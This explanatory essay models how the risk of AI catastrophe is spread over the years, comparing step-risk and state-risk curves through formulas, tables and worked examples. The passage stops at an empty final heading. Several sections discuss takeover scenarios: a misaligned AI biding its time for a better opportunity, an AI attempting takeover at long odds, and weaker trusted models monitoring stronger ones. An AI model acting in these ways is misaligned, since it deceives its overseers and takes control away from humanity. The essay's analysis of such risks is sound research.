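# How the risk of AI catastrophe is spread over the years: step-risk and state-risk curves compared

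## What step risk, state risk and yearly risk mean

Forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) usually give a single probability that AI will have driven humanity extinct, or permanently taken control from it, by a distant date such as 2050 or 2100. That figure doesn't show how the risk is spread over the years before then. Two forecasters can agree on 10% by 2100 and still disagree about 2035, because one thinks the danger comes when AI first becomes capable of causing a catastrophe and the other thinks it comes from living with such systems in the years afterwards.

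The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A *state risk* comes from being in a certain state, and it builds up with the time spent there. A *step risk* comes from moving into a new state. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020) but calls step risk "transition risk", as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, points out.

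Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. In the EA Forum wiki entry *State vs. step risk*, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody deflects it, only because there is an extra year in which it could hit. The standard example of a step risk is the creation of superintelligence, an AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, follows Bostrom here and describes a spike of risk during or just after the event, with no further growth afterwards.

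A rough test for a state risk is whether doubling the time doubles the risk. Twice as many years of exposure to asteroids means about twice the risk, at least while the risk is small, but a transition that takes twice as long is not in general twice as dangerous. A per-century figure can therefore be divided evenly among the years for a state risk, but not for a step risk. McAleese takes from Ord a total natural risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century and estimates that delaying superintelligence by one year adds a hundredth of that, or 0.0001%. This is reasonable because humanity is about as exposed to natural disasters in one year as in the next. Ord's estimate for unaligned AI over the same century is about 10%, which would come to 0.1% a year if divided the same way. Anyone who regards AI as a step risk should reject that yearly figure, because it assigns as much danger to each year before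 superintelligence as to the year of its creation.

McAleese argues that AI is a step risk because a superintelligence would either cause the catastrophe soon or be aligned (pursue the goals that people meant it to have) and powerful enough to prevent every later catastrophe. The argument works only if the first dangerous system has one of these two effects. If it is strong enough to cause a catastrophe but too weak to protect anyone against its successors, or if its owners never use it for protection, the world after its arrival is itself a vulnerable state. The economist Li Gan allows for this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan counts the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world as state hazard, because a model in longer use has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard, for Gan, is the danger of training a stronger model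 whose properties nobody yet knows.

In older discussions, the vulnerable state is usually the world *before* superintelligence, with its nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and AI is the risky way out of it. Bostrom judged the risk of waiting in that state to be low relative to the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, the notes of a reading group on his book. Here, the state is instead the time during which dangerous AI systems exist, and *arrival* is the moment when AI first has the capability that a catastrophe requires. That capability varies by author. McAleese has superintelligence in mind, while Gan models a rise in capability from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

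### Four numbers that pass for "the risk in 2035"

Imagine 1,000 futures, all equally likely as seen from today. By the start of 2035, dangerous AI has arrived in 500 of them and has already caused the catastrophe in 100 of those. That leaves 900 futures without a catastrophe, 400 with dangerous AI and 500 without it. To keep the counting simple, dangerous AI doesn't arrive in any more futures during 2035. The catastrophe happens that year in 36 of the 400. The question "What is the risk in 2035?" could then have any of four answers.

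| Quantity | What it measures | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative risk | The catastrophe has happened by the end of 2035 | 136 of 1,000 | 13.6% |
| Annual risk | It happens during 2035, as seen from today | 36 of 1,000 | 3.6% |
| Hazard | It happens during 2035, given that it has not happened before | 36 of 900 | 4% |
| Risk given arrival | It happens during 2035, given that dangerous systems exist and it has not happened before | 36 of 400 | 9% |

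All four figures are correct, and the largest is almost four times the smallest. Annual risk and hazard are close in the table only because few futures have ended by 2035, and the gap between them grows as more futures end. With a constant hazard rate of 0.1 a year, the annual risk seen from today is 9.5% in the first year and 3.9% in the tenth. It falls only because fewer futures last until the tenth year, and people alive then are in as much danger as people were in the first.

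"Risk given arrival" is ambiguous too. The 9% in the table covers a single year. The *risk-to-arrival ratio* is the share of futures with an arrival in which the catastrophe has happened so far, which is cumulative risk divided by the cumulative probability of arrival. Here it is 136 of 500, or 27.2%. The *risk per arrival*, p, is the share of arrivals that will eventually lead to catastrophe, and for these 500 it is at least 27.2%. McAleese opens with a question about risk per arrival, asking how likely a superintelligence created today would be to cause an existential catastrophe. He answers 50%, and calls the figure very uncertain.

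Hazard needs a more exact definition, because the models run in continuous time. The *hazard rate* is the probability per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Write R(t) for the cumulative risk by time t. The survival probability is then 1 − R(t), the chance of having come through to t without a catastrophe, and the hazard rate is the speed at which R grows divided by that chance:

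hazard rate at t = R′(t) / (1 − R(t))

Unlike probabilities, hazard rates can be added up over time. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month that lasts a year. The cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability is lower than 12% because the later months add risk only if no catastrophe has already happened. The gap is much wider at higher levels. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39, which is too high to be a probability. The difference has some practical importance because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, and Gan models that cap as a limit on the hazard rate.

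Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, models a state risk as a constant hazard rate, under which the survival probability declines exponentially. He models a transition risk as "an impulse of hazard", an instantaneous spike that multiplies the survival probability by some weight w. If w is 0.9, one in ten surviving futures ends at that moment. Sandberg adds that when the date of the transition is random, the sudden drop becomes a gentler decline of the same total size. A forecaster who is sure that there is a single dangerous moment, but doesn't know when it will come, will therefore publish a smooth curve.

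### From arrival to catastrophe

A forecast of this sort has two ingredients, when the capability arrives and what happens next, and it helps to keep them apart.

The *arrival density*, f(t), is the probability per year, seen from today, that arrival happens at time t. Adding it up from today to t gives the *cumulative arrival probability*, F(t). In the example used for all the curves, the capability has an 80% chance of arriving, spread evenly over the next ten years, and a 20% chance of never arriving. Then f is 0.08 a year for ten years and zero after that, while F rises in a straight line from 8% after one year to 40% after five and 80% after ten, where it stays. These numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates. No real forecaster would be so sure that a capability that hasn't arrived in ten years never will.

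The 8% is a probability seen from today, and the difference between annual risk and hazard applies to arrival as well as to catastrophe. Out of 100 futures, arrival happens in 8 during the first year and in another 8 during the tenth. By the start of the tenth year, only 28 futures remain in which arrival hasn't happened, so a person in one of them should put the chance of arrival in the coming year at 8 in 28, or about 29%. If the 8% were the chance each year *given that arrival has not happened yet*, the total after ten years would be 57% instead of 80%.

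For what happens next, the *delay function*, G(u), gives the probability that the catastrophe has happened within u years after arrival. The cumulative risk combines the two:

R(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(s) G(t − s) ds

To get the cumulative risk by time t, we multiply the probability of arrival at each date s between now and t by the chance that catastrophe follows within t − s years, then add up the results. For illustration, suppose that arrivals come only at the start of a year, with an 8% probability for each year, and that catastrophe follows within one year of arrival in 10% of cases, within two years in 15% and within three years in 18%. Three years from now, arrival at the start of the first year contributes 8% × 18% = 1.44% to the cumulative risk, arrival at the start of the second contributes 8% × 15% = 1.2%, and arrival at the start of the third contributes 8% × 10% = 0.8%. The total is 3.44%.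 The probability of arrival by then is 24%, so the risk-to-arrival ratio is about 14%. This is below 18% because less time has passed since the later arrivals.

Step risk and state risk are now two choices of G. If the danger lies in the arrival itself, G jumps to p at once and stays there:

G(u) = p for every u ≥ 0

If the danger continues for as long as the systems exist, at a constant hazard rate λ, then G starts at zero and climbs:

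G(u) = 1 − e^(−λu)

For a step risk, the cumulative risk curve is a scaled-down copy of the arrival curve, while for a state risk it lags behind the arrival curve and keeps rising after arrivals stop.

The formula assumes that the risk depends on the time since arrival and not on the date of arrival. Many people who work on AI safety would reject this. McAleese, for example, guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, so his 50% risk for superintelligence created today becomes 40% if it is created ten years later. This is easy to fix by letting p depend on the arrival date s. The formula also treats arrival as a single event. In Gan's model, capability rises continuously and every unit gained adds step hazard, so there are in effect very many small arrivals. A single threshold is a reasonable simplification if one capability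 matters far more than the others, but a poor one if the danger grows gradually with each new model.

### Which catastrophe

In the running example, the catastrophe is human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control, caused by AI. Published sources define the event differently. Ord's existential catastrophes in *The Precipice* include extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but stays locked into a terrible form. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) refers to "extinction of humanity or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive". Gan's *Risk Ceilings* uses an irreversible loss of human control over AI, while Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses "a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI" and does not require the loss to be irreversible. Both of Gan's papers still use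 the same 75% probability for an 18-month period of rapid progress, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. That number can be exactly right for both events only if every loss of control is permanent and every catastrophic failure involves a loss of control.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* also separates decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones, but this distinction is different from the one between step and state risks. A decisive catastrophe is a single large-scale event, and such an event can be a state risk. An asteroid strike, for example, is decisive and could happen in any year.

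The choice of event can also change the apparent delay. Suppose an AI takes control in the month it arrives and the last humans die fifteen years later. G then jumps at once in a forecast of lost control, as it should for a step risk, but stays at zero for fifteen years in a forecast of extinction based on the same story. Someone who saw only the dates could easily conclude that the extinction forecaster believed in state risk.

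## The curve when the danger lies in the arrival itself

A step risk makes the general formula for cumulative risk very short. The delay function equals p from the moment of arrival onwards, so p comes out of the integral as a constant and leaves F(t):

R(t) = p F(t)

The annual risk is the yearly increase of this curve:

annual risk at t = p f(t)

The most dangerous year is therefore the one in which arrival is most likely, and the danger ends when arrivals end. In the running example, arrival has an 8% chance each year for ten years and carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, so the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.8%. After that, the annual risk is zero and the cumulative risk stays at 8%. A forecaster who believed this would give the same probability of catastrophe by 2050 as by 2100.

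Dividing the annual risk by the survival probability gives the hazard rate:

hazard rate at t = p f(t) / (1 − p F(t))

In the example, the hazard starts at 0.8% a year and rises to 0.87% by the end of the tenth year, because the annual risk stays the same while the number of surviving futures falls. This is the hazard for someone who can't tell whether dangerous AI has arrived. Take 1,000 futures. By the start of the tenth year, dangerous AI has arrived in 720 of them and the catastrophe has happened in 72, which leaves 648 survivors with dangerous AI and 280 without it. Another 80 arrivals during the tenth year bring 8 more catastrophes, all among the 280. Someone who doesn't know whether dangerous AI has arrived therefore faces a risk of 8 in 928, or about 0.9%. The risk is 8 in 280, or about 2.9%, for someone who knows it hasn't arrived yet, and zero for someone who knows it has.

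People who learn that dangerous AI has existed for a year without a catastrophe can stop worrying about one if the risk is a pure step risk, but if it is a state risk, they have learned that the dangerous period has begun.

### Risk that depends on the arrival date

If p varies with the arrival date s, it has to stay inside the integral:

R(t) = ∫₀ᵗ p(s) f(s) ds

The annual risk is then p(t) f(t). The arrival density in the running example is flat, so McAleese's decline of one percentage point a year from 50% makes the risk curve slope downwards, from about 4% in the first year to 3.2% in the tenth. The total risk is 36%.

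When the arrival density f has a peak, a falling p makes the risk peak earlier. Risk peaks when the percentage growth of f exactly offsets the percentage fall of p, so f must still be rising at that point. Suppose arrival dates follow a bell curve centred 20 years from now, with a standard deviation of 10 years. With McAleese's decline in p, risk peaks about 17 years from now, three years before the arrival density does. If p falls by a constant percentage each year, the shift is that percentage times the square of the standard deviation. A fall of 2% a year moves the peak two years earlier when the standard deviation is 10 years, but only six months earlier when it is 5. The shift is therefore larger for forecasters who are less sure of the arrival date.

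The straight-line decline is doubtful. A commenter on the forum version of McAleese's paper found it hard to believe that going from 50% to 49% would take about as long as going from 2% to 1%. McAleese had assumed that growth in the number of researchers and the relevance of their work would cancel out diminishing returns. He later added an exponential decline to his graph. Over ten years the choice hardly matters, because an exponential decline of 2% a year takes the risk from 50% to 41%, compared with 40% on the straight line. After fifty years the straight line reaches zero, while the exponential is still at 18%.

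*Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, from the research group Forethought, compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and concludes that the risk of an AI takeover is probably lower in the later ones. Safety researchers would have more money, people and knowledge by then, and capabilities would probably rise more slowly after automation. The slower rise matters because the most promising defences use weaker, trusted models to monitor and constrain stronger ones, and these defences work less well if the stronger models improve very quickly. The best counterargument in the note is that current methods may be unusually safe. Today's models learn from human writing and come to understand human values well, whereas a later method might resemble training an AI from scratch to win strategy games. In that case p could rise with the arrival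 date instead of falling, and the risk peak would come after the arrival peak.

Published forecasts rarely give p by arrival date. In *Forecasting thread*, Lifland (2022) asked EA Forum readers for such forecasts, because he knew of no survey that had asked for them, and posted his own exploratory forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The table below spreads each of his probabilities evenly over the years of its period.

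| AGI arrives | Probability | Risk if it does | Contribution to total risk | Arrival per year | Catastrophe per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | – | – |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 0.96% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% | 2.8% | 1.54% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 1.25% | 0.63% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% | – | – |

The contributions add up to 50.45%, which fits Lifland's overall estimate of about 50%. His p falls by about ten points between the late 2020s and 2050, less than half as fast as McAleese's. He expected extra time to help mainly in futures where alignment takes hard technical work, and only slightly in those where success also depends on governments and companies coordinating to slow down.

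This decline is too gentle to move the peak out of the 2030s. The late 2020s would be more dangerous per year only if the risk for an arrival in the 2030s were below about 34%, rather than 55%. But the decline does shift some of the risk toward earlier years. Arrival is 1.75 times as likely per year in the 2030s as in the late 2020s, while catastrophe is only 1.6 times as likely. If arrival dates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, a decline of roughly 1% a year, about what Lifland's figures imply, would move the peak a year earlier.

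The last column of the table is correct only if catastrophe immediately follows arrival. Lifland gave the risk by the date of *arrival*, and an AGI that arrives in 2038 could cause a catastrophe in 2045. He also told a reader he wasn't confident that the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, especially if "AGI" is defined weakly. His view may therefore include a delay that the table leaves out. A third of his total risk comes from arrivals after 2060, and converting that part into yearly figures requires an assumption about when those arrivals happen.

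People can also choose the arrival date to some extent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, where the patient could die while waiting for a safer operation. In Bostrom's model, the probability of catastrophe at launch falls as safety work advances, and the best launch date for people alive today depends on how quickly it falls. An early launch is best when safety progress is very fast or very slow, and the longest waits are best when it is in between. If developers behaved roughly like this, p and f would not be independent. News that safety research was going better than expected would lower the risk per arrival and could also move the arrival curve.

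### Lags between arrival and catastrophe

Even a quick catastrophe takes some time. If it always comes L years after arrival, the whole risk curve moves L years to the right:

R(t) = p F(t − L)

With a lag of two years, the running example has no risk in the first two years, then 0.8% a year until the end of the twelfth. After five years the cumulative risk is 2.4% and the probability of arrival is 40%, so the risk-to-arrival ratio is 6%. The ratio reaches 8% after ten years and its final value of 10% after twelve. An uncertain lag also spreads the risk over more years, without changing the total of 8%. If any lag between zero and four years is equally likely, the annual risk rises steadily from zero to 0.8% over the first four years, stays there until the end of the tenth, and falls steadily back to zero by the end of the fourteenth.

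The length of the lag depends on which capability counts as arrival. In a 2014 survey that McAleese cites, Müller and Bostrom asked experts how long superintelligence would take to follow a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. These answers are old, and the gap may well be shorter than the experts thought. A constant chance of 5% a year fits both answers closely. If a forecaster believes in a sudden 10% risk at superintelligence but dates arrival by the earlier, human-level machine, the risk after arrival is therefore about 0.5% a year at first and continues for decades. This looks like a state risk, although the forecaster believes in a step, until the cumulative risk after arrival levels off at 10% in the long run.

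A catastrophe that requires AI to be running much of the economy would come later still. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work less than three years after it becomes able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 50% chance that this will take less than ten years. Developers could also delay deployment on purpose. For many settings of his model, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which would put the danger at deployment rather than at arrival.

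The lag can be negative. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. This might happen years before anyone deploys a superhuman AGI. If it came two years before arrival in the running example, the cumulative risk after three years would be 4%, compared with 2.4% without a lag, and the risk-to-arrival ratio would be about 17%, well above p.

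### Several thresholds

AI might pass more than one dangerous threshold. Suppose a first capability has an 80% chance of arriving in the next five years, spread evenly across them, and carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. If it arrives without causing one, a second capability follows exactly eight years later and carries a 10% risk. The annual risk is then 0.32% in years one to five, zero in years six to eight, and about 1.57% in years nine to thirteen. The last figure is slightly below 1.6% because the first capability has already caused a catastrophe in some futures. The total risk over the thirteen years is 9.4%. The curve has two humps, so the years of zero risk after the first hump don't show that the danger is over.

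McAleese applies the same reasoning to technologies other than AI. He combines Ord's estimates of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity and 1 in 50 for other such risks into a total risk of about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Superintelligence might spare humanity those steps if it arrived before them. McAleese points out that bringing superintelligence forward would also leave less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit.

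Surviving one threshold can also be evidence about the risk at the next. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% for the first threshold because she thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 10% risk, or hard, with a 90% risk. Alignment is easy in nine out of ten futures without a catastrophe at the first threshold, so her risk for a similar second threshold should fall to 18%. Another forecaster is sure that each threshold carries an independent 50% risk, so he learns nothing from survival and stays at 50%. Their curves have the same first hump, but his second hump is much larger than hers.

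With more thresholds spaced closer together, the humps merge into a smooth curve. The limit is Gan's model, in which capability rises continuously.

### Does the risk stop after superintelligence?

McAleese gave two reasons why the risk stops growing: either the catastrophe has already happened, or an aligned superintelligence will prevent any later one.

The first reason is clearly true, but it applies only to the share p of arrivals that end in catastrophe, and it doesn't establish how soon the catastrophe comes. The second reason has to account for the remaining arrivals, which are half of the total at McAleese's 50% risk and 90% at the running example's 10%. So the lower the risk per arrival, the more a pure step depends on what happens in the futures that survive.

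That second reason is much weaker. The commenter who doubted the straight-line decline also asked why an aligned AI should reduce other existential risks to zero. McAleese answered that very low risk follows by definition, since an aligned AI is not itself much of a danger and a superintelligent one is powerful enough to greatly reduce the other risks. That may be true of an AI that is both aligned and superintelligent, but a future without an immediate catastrophe might not contain one. A misaligned AI might be waiting for a better opportunity, or its developers might be restraining it for now. Another commenter pointed out that governments might go to war against an AGI that was only moderately superhuman. McAleese agreed that conflict could be more likely just before or just after the first superintelligence, which would put some of the risk before the step.

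His own paper contains the clearest counterexample. He writes that the world could face very high levels of state risk if hardware became so cheap that anyone could create a superintelligence on a personal computer. He hopes that a large, well-funded laboratory will build superintelligence first and that its aligned AI will then stop others from building dangerous systems. This hope rests on a prediction about what powerful people and their AI will choose to do, which might be wrong.

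### One chance to get it right

The case for a pure step is strongest when p is close to 1, because there are then almost no surviving futures for the second reason to apply to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take this position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* reports that their claim covers any group that builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". In their view, then, p depends on the methods rather than the date itself, and would stay near 1 until the methods changed. In the running example, p = 1 gives an annual risk of 8% and a total of 80%, and the only surviving futures are the 20% in which superintelligence never comes.

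In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers can study and fix an AI's failures while it is too weak to kill everyone, but can't test whether their safety methods will work once it is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out how he would behave as the real dictator of a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up. Researchers could try to convince a weaker AI that it has a real chance to take over, but an AI they can fool this way differs from one that has such a chance and understands it. They could also study the AI's internal workings to predict what it would do, but the prediction would depend on a theory that nobody had tested in the situation that matters. Setting several superintelligences to police one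 another has the same problem, because that scheme too would have to work the first time.

Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, objects that this argument needs a sharp break between current systems and superintelligence, because people get more than one attempt if AI improves continuously, even quite fast. Yudkowsky denied that his argument depends on a fast takeoff. Collier later conceded, in a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, that she had overstated the point, but still held that the book needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. In the forum discussion of *More Was Possible*, a defender of the book noted that the AI in its fictional takeover holds off from an intelligence explosion because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem.

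An alignment researcher makes the objection more concretely in the debate under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Companies release a long sequence of gradually more capable models, and dangerous abilities in hacking or biology appear at different stages. If the models were becoming deceptive, people would see increasingly large failures long before a model could kill everyone. Humanity might still fail, but it would have "had many shots and missed them all". One reply is that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap, because at some point a failure kills the people who would have learned from it. Another participant adds that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might attempt a takeover if it expected stronger rivals soon. Such an attempt would give people a warning, but it would also mean that some of the risk comes before the threshold.

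The reply is right that some system will eventually be the first that could succeed, and that nobody will have tested it under those conditions. This is a reason to think that p is high, or at least hard to measure, but not that all the risk falls on one date. Different systems could reach that point at different times, and each would be untested in its own way. Bostrom, who uses a single launch date in his model, accepts that the real process may be a gradual series of advances and deployments.

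Gradual progress could lower p as well as spread the danger out. A commenter under *The Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, judged that three years of work with near-human AGI would make an AI takeover look a third as likely. That would cut a p of 90% to 30%, so seven in ten arrivals would leave survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the risk to end with the first superintelligence because nobody would be left to face it. Forecasters with a much lower p need a separate reason to believe that the survivors would be safe.

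## The curve when the danger continues after arrival

If nothing makes people safe once dangerous AI has arrived without causing a catastrophe, they go on living with systems that could cause one in any later year. In the simplest model of this, the hazard rate is a constant λ from arrival onwards, and the general formula for cumulative risk becomes:

R(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(s) (1 − e^(−λ(t − s))) ds

Differentiating this gives the annual risk:

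annual risk at t = λ (F(t) − R(t))

The difference between F(t) and R(t) is the share of futures in which dangerous AI exists and the catastrophe could still happen. R(t) is tiny at first, so the annual risk is close to λF(t) and grows with the probability that dangerous AI has already arrived. The annual risk from a step depends instead on the probability that it arrives that year.

In the running example, a hazard rate of 0.16% a year gives about the same cumulative risk by year 70 as a step risk of 10% per arrival. The integral has an exact solution. For the first ten years it is

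R(t) = 0.08 × (t − (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ)

and after that it is

R(t) = 0.8 − 0.08 × e^(−λt) × (e^(10λ) − 1) / λ

The table compares the two assumptions.

| Year | Annual, step risk | Cumulative, step risk | Annual, state risk | Cumulative, state risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 4.0% | 0.057% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 8.0% | 0.121% | 0.64% |
| 11 | 0 | 8.0% | 0.127% | 0.76% |
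| 20 | 0 | 8.0% | 0.125% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 0 | 8.0% | 0.119% | 5.6% |
| 70 | 0 | 8.0% | 0.115% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 8.0% | 0.110% | 11.3% |
| 500 | 0 | 8.0% | 0.058% | 43.8% |

Two forecasters who agree on 8% by year 70 can therefore differ by a factor of twelve about year 10.

A rough calculation confirms the state-risk figures. By year 10, dangerous AI has arrived in 80% of futures and has existed in those futures for an average of five years, so the risk is about 80% × 5 years × 0.16% per year = 0.64%. The average exposure rises to 15 years by year 20 and 65 years by year 70, which gives risks of 1.92% and 8.3%. The exact figure for year 70 is lower, at 7.9%, because futures that have already ended are no longer at risk.

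At first, doubling the time more than doubles the cumulative state risk. The risk quadruples between years 5 and 10, from 0.16% to 0.64%, because by year 10 twice as many futures have dangerous AI and the systems in them have existed for twice as long on average. Doubling the time comes close to doubling the risk only after arrivals stop. Between years 35 and 70, the risk rises from 3.7% to 7.9%.

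### Why the annual risk eventually falls

The annual risk rises as long as dangerous AI arrives in more futures each year than catastrophes end. In the running example, arrivals stop abruptly, so the risk peaks in year 11. If arrivals ended more gradually, the peak would come much later. With the bell curve of arrival dates centred 20 years from now and a standard deviation of 10 years, a step risk peaks after 20 years, while a state risk peaks after about 27 years if the hazard rate is 10% a year and after about 45 years if it is 0.16%. At the lower rate, catastrophes end so few futures that even a small number of late arrivals keeps the annual risk rising.

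After the peak, the annual risk falls because fewer futures are left in which the catastrophe could still happen, as under any constant hazard. With a hazard rate of 10% a year, the running example has 506 such futures out of 1,000 at the end of year 10 and 186 ten years later, so the annual risk falls from 4.8% in year 11 to 1.8% in year 21. With a hazard rate of 0.16% a year, the annual risk takes 433 years to halve.

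The hazard also falls for someone who doesn't know whether dangerous AI has arrived, because long survival is evidence that it hasn't. With λ at 0.16% a year, the catastrophe has happened in 637 of the 1,000 futures by year 1,000. Dangerous AI exists in another 163, and it never arrived in the other 200. A survivor who doesn't know which of these last two groups they are in faces a hazard of about 0.07% a year, less than half of λ.

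### A danger with no end

The state-risk curve passes the step-risk curve in year 71 and keeps rising toward 80%, the whole probability of arrival, while the step-risk curve levels off at 8%. The state-risk curve would approach 80% at any constant hazard rate above zero, because a danger that never ends eventually causes a catastrophe. So the risk per arrival, p, is 100% in this model, compared with 10% for the step risk, although the two forecasts look the same at year 70.

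*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) makes the same point about extinction from causes other than AI. A small constant hazard m makes extinction eventually certain, and humanity's expected lifespan is 1/m. At 0.16% a year, that is 625 years after arrival. Few people who put the risk of catastrophe at 8% over the next 70 years would also say it is nearly certain within a few thousand years. They presumably expect the danger to end, perhaps at an unpredictable date, or the hazard to change.

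People might also choose to end the danger by no longer using the AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should use an AI that raises growth to 10% a year and carries a constant risk of extinction. If that risk is 1% a year and well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the answer is 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the chance of extinction has reached one in three. If the risk is 2% a year, the best choice is not to use the AI at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and his model simplifies by making all the growth and risk happen at once, so he doesn't forecast any dates. The model does show that the total risk depends on the length of exposure as well as on λ. It also assumes that people can still switch the AI off, which is doubtful for the systems that cause most concern.

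### Hazards that rise

A constant hazard means that the fiftieth year after arrival is exactly as dangerous as the first. To relax this, let the hazard rate vary with the time since arrival and write H(u) for its sum over the first u years. The delay function is then

G(u) = 1 − e^(−H(u))

If H grows without limit, every arrival eventually leads to catastrophe, as happens with a constant hazard. If H levels off, some futures with dangerous AI never have a catastrophe, so p is below 100%.

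Growiec and Prettner measure time from an AI takeover, when AI begins to make the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. They expect this to be irreversible. The running example would count the takeover itself as the catastrophe, so their curves show how long people survive after losing control.

Extinction could follow in several ways, each with a different delay function. An AI that doesn't care about people at all kills them immediately, which is a step risk. If the AI's goals leave out something people need, such as fresh water, people might die only when the AI discovers how to do without it. The lag is fixed if the date of that discovery is known, but if the discovery is equally likely in every year, the hazard is constant. In a third case, economic growth has side effects that slowly become more dangerous. These might be new weapons, pollution, or a loss of purpose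 among people who no longer make any important decisions.

For this third case Growiec and Prettner start from an earlier model in which the hazard rises with consumption, C, and falls with the amount of safety goods, S:

hazard rate = constant × C^ε × S^(−β)

The hazard can rise at first and then fall if a society notices the danger and spends more on safety. But if the AI's goals were fixed before anyone understood the danger, safety spending may be zero. In that case, the safety term drops out of the hazard equation and the hazard grows as a power of consumption.

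For their calculations they use two milder versions, both without mitigation. In the first, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption:

hazard rate = ε × log C

If consumption C grows exponentially at rate g, the hazard then rises by only a fixed amount each year. If C starts at 1, the minimum that people need to survive, the hazard after u years is εgu and the survival probability is e^(−εgu²/2). Extinction is still certain in the long run. The expected time until extinction is √(π / (2εg)), so quadrupling the growth rate halves it.

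The second version has an upper limit, m̄:

hazard rate = m̄ × (1 − e^(−ζ(C − 1)))

Growiec and Prettner set ζ to 0.00005. If consumption starts at 1 and grows by 30% a year, the hazard reaches 5% of its limit after 23 years, half after 32 and 95% after 37. This is roughly a constant hazard that starts after about three decades. Their own calculations start from today's consumption, which is higher, so the hazard rises sooner. Extinction remains certain, because the cumulative hazard grows without limit if the hazard settles at any level above zero.

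The next table applies these hazards, and one that declines, to the running example. The hazard levels are chosen so that every row gives about 8% by year 70.

| Hazard after arrival | By year 10 | By year 20 | By year 70 | By year 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.74% a year, halves every ten years | 2.3% | 5.3% | 8.0% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Constant at 0.16% a year | 0.6% | 1.9% | 7.9% | 11.3% | 80% |
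| Starts at zero, rises by 0.005 percentage points a year | 0.07% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 16.2% | 80% |
| Rises after about 30 years to a limit of 0.31% a year | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 8.0% | 14.4% | 80% |

In the logarithmic version, the hazard rises steadily, and the expected time to catastrophe is 177 years after arrival instead of 625. The annual risk seen from today still peaks about 140 years after arrival, because from then on the chance that no catastrophe has yet happened falls faster than the hazard rises.

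Growiec and Prettner also ask how much hazard a planner who cares about human welfare would accept in return for faster growth. With growth of 30% a year, a discount rate of 3% and what they consider realistic risk aversion, the upper limit m̄ would have to be below about 0.009% a year, roughly an eighteenth of the running example's hazard. If the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never develop the AI. The acceptable m̄ rises to about 1.7% a year if people value consumption in proportion to its logarithm. These are judgments about what risk would be worth taking. Nobody has estimated ε or m̄ from data, so the results show how the assumed hazards behave but are not evidence that the real hazard behaves the same way.

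Rising capability is a more direct reason for the hazard to grow than rising consumption. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes, for illustration, that three quarters of the total hazard from rapid AI development comes in the second half of the capability range. If the hazard grows exponentially with capability, each unit of progress is then nine times as dangerous at the top of the range as at the bottom. The risk would come even later if capability rose slowly for years, and much earlier if AI soon automated its own development.

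### Hazards that decline

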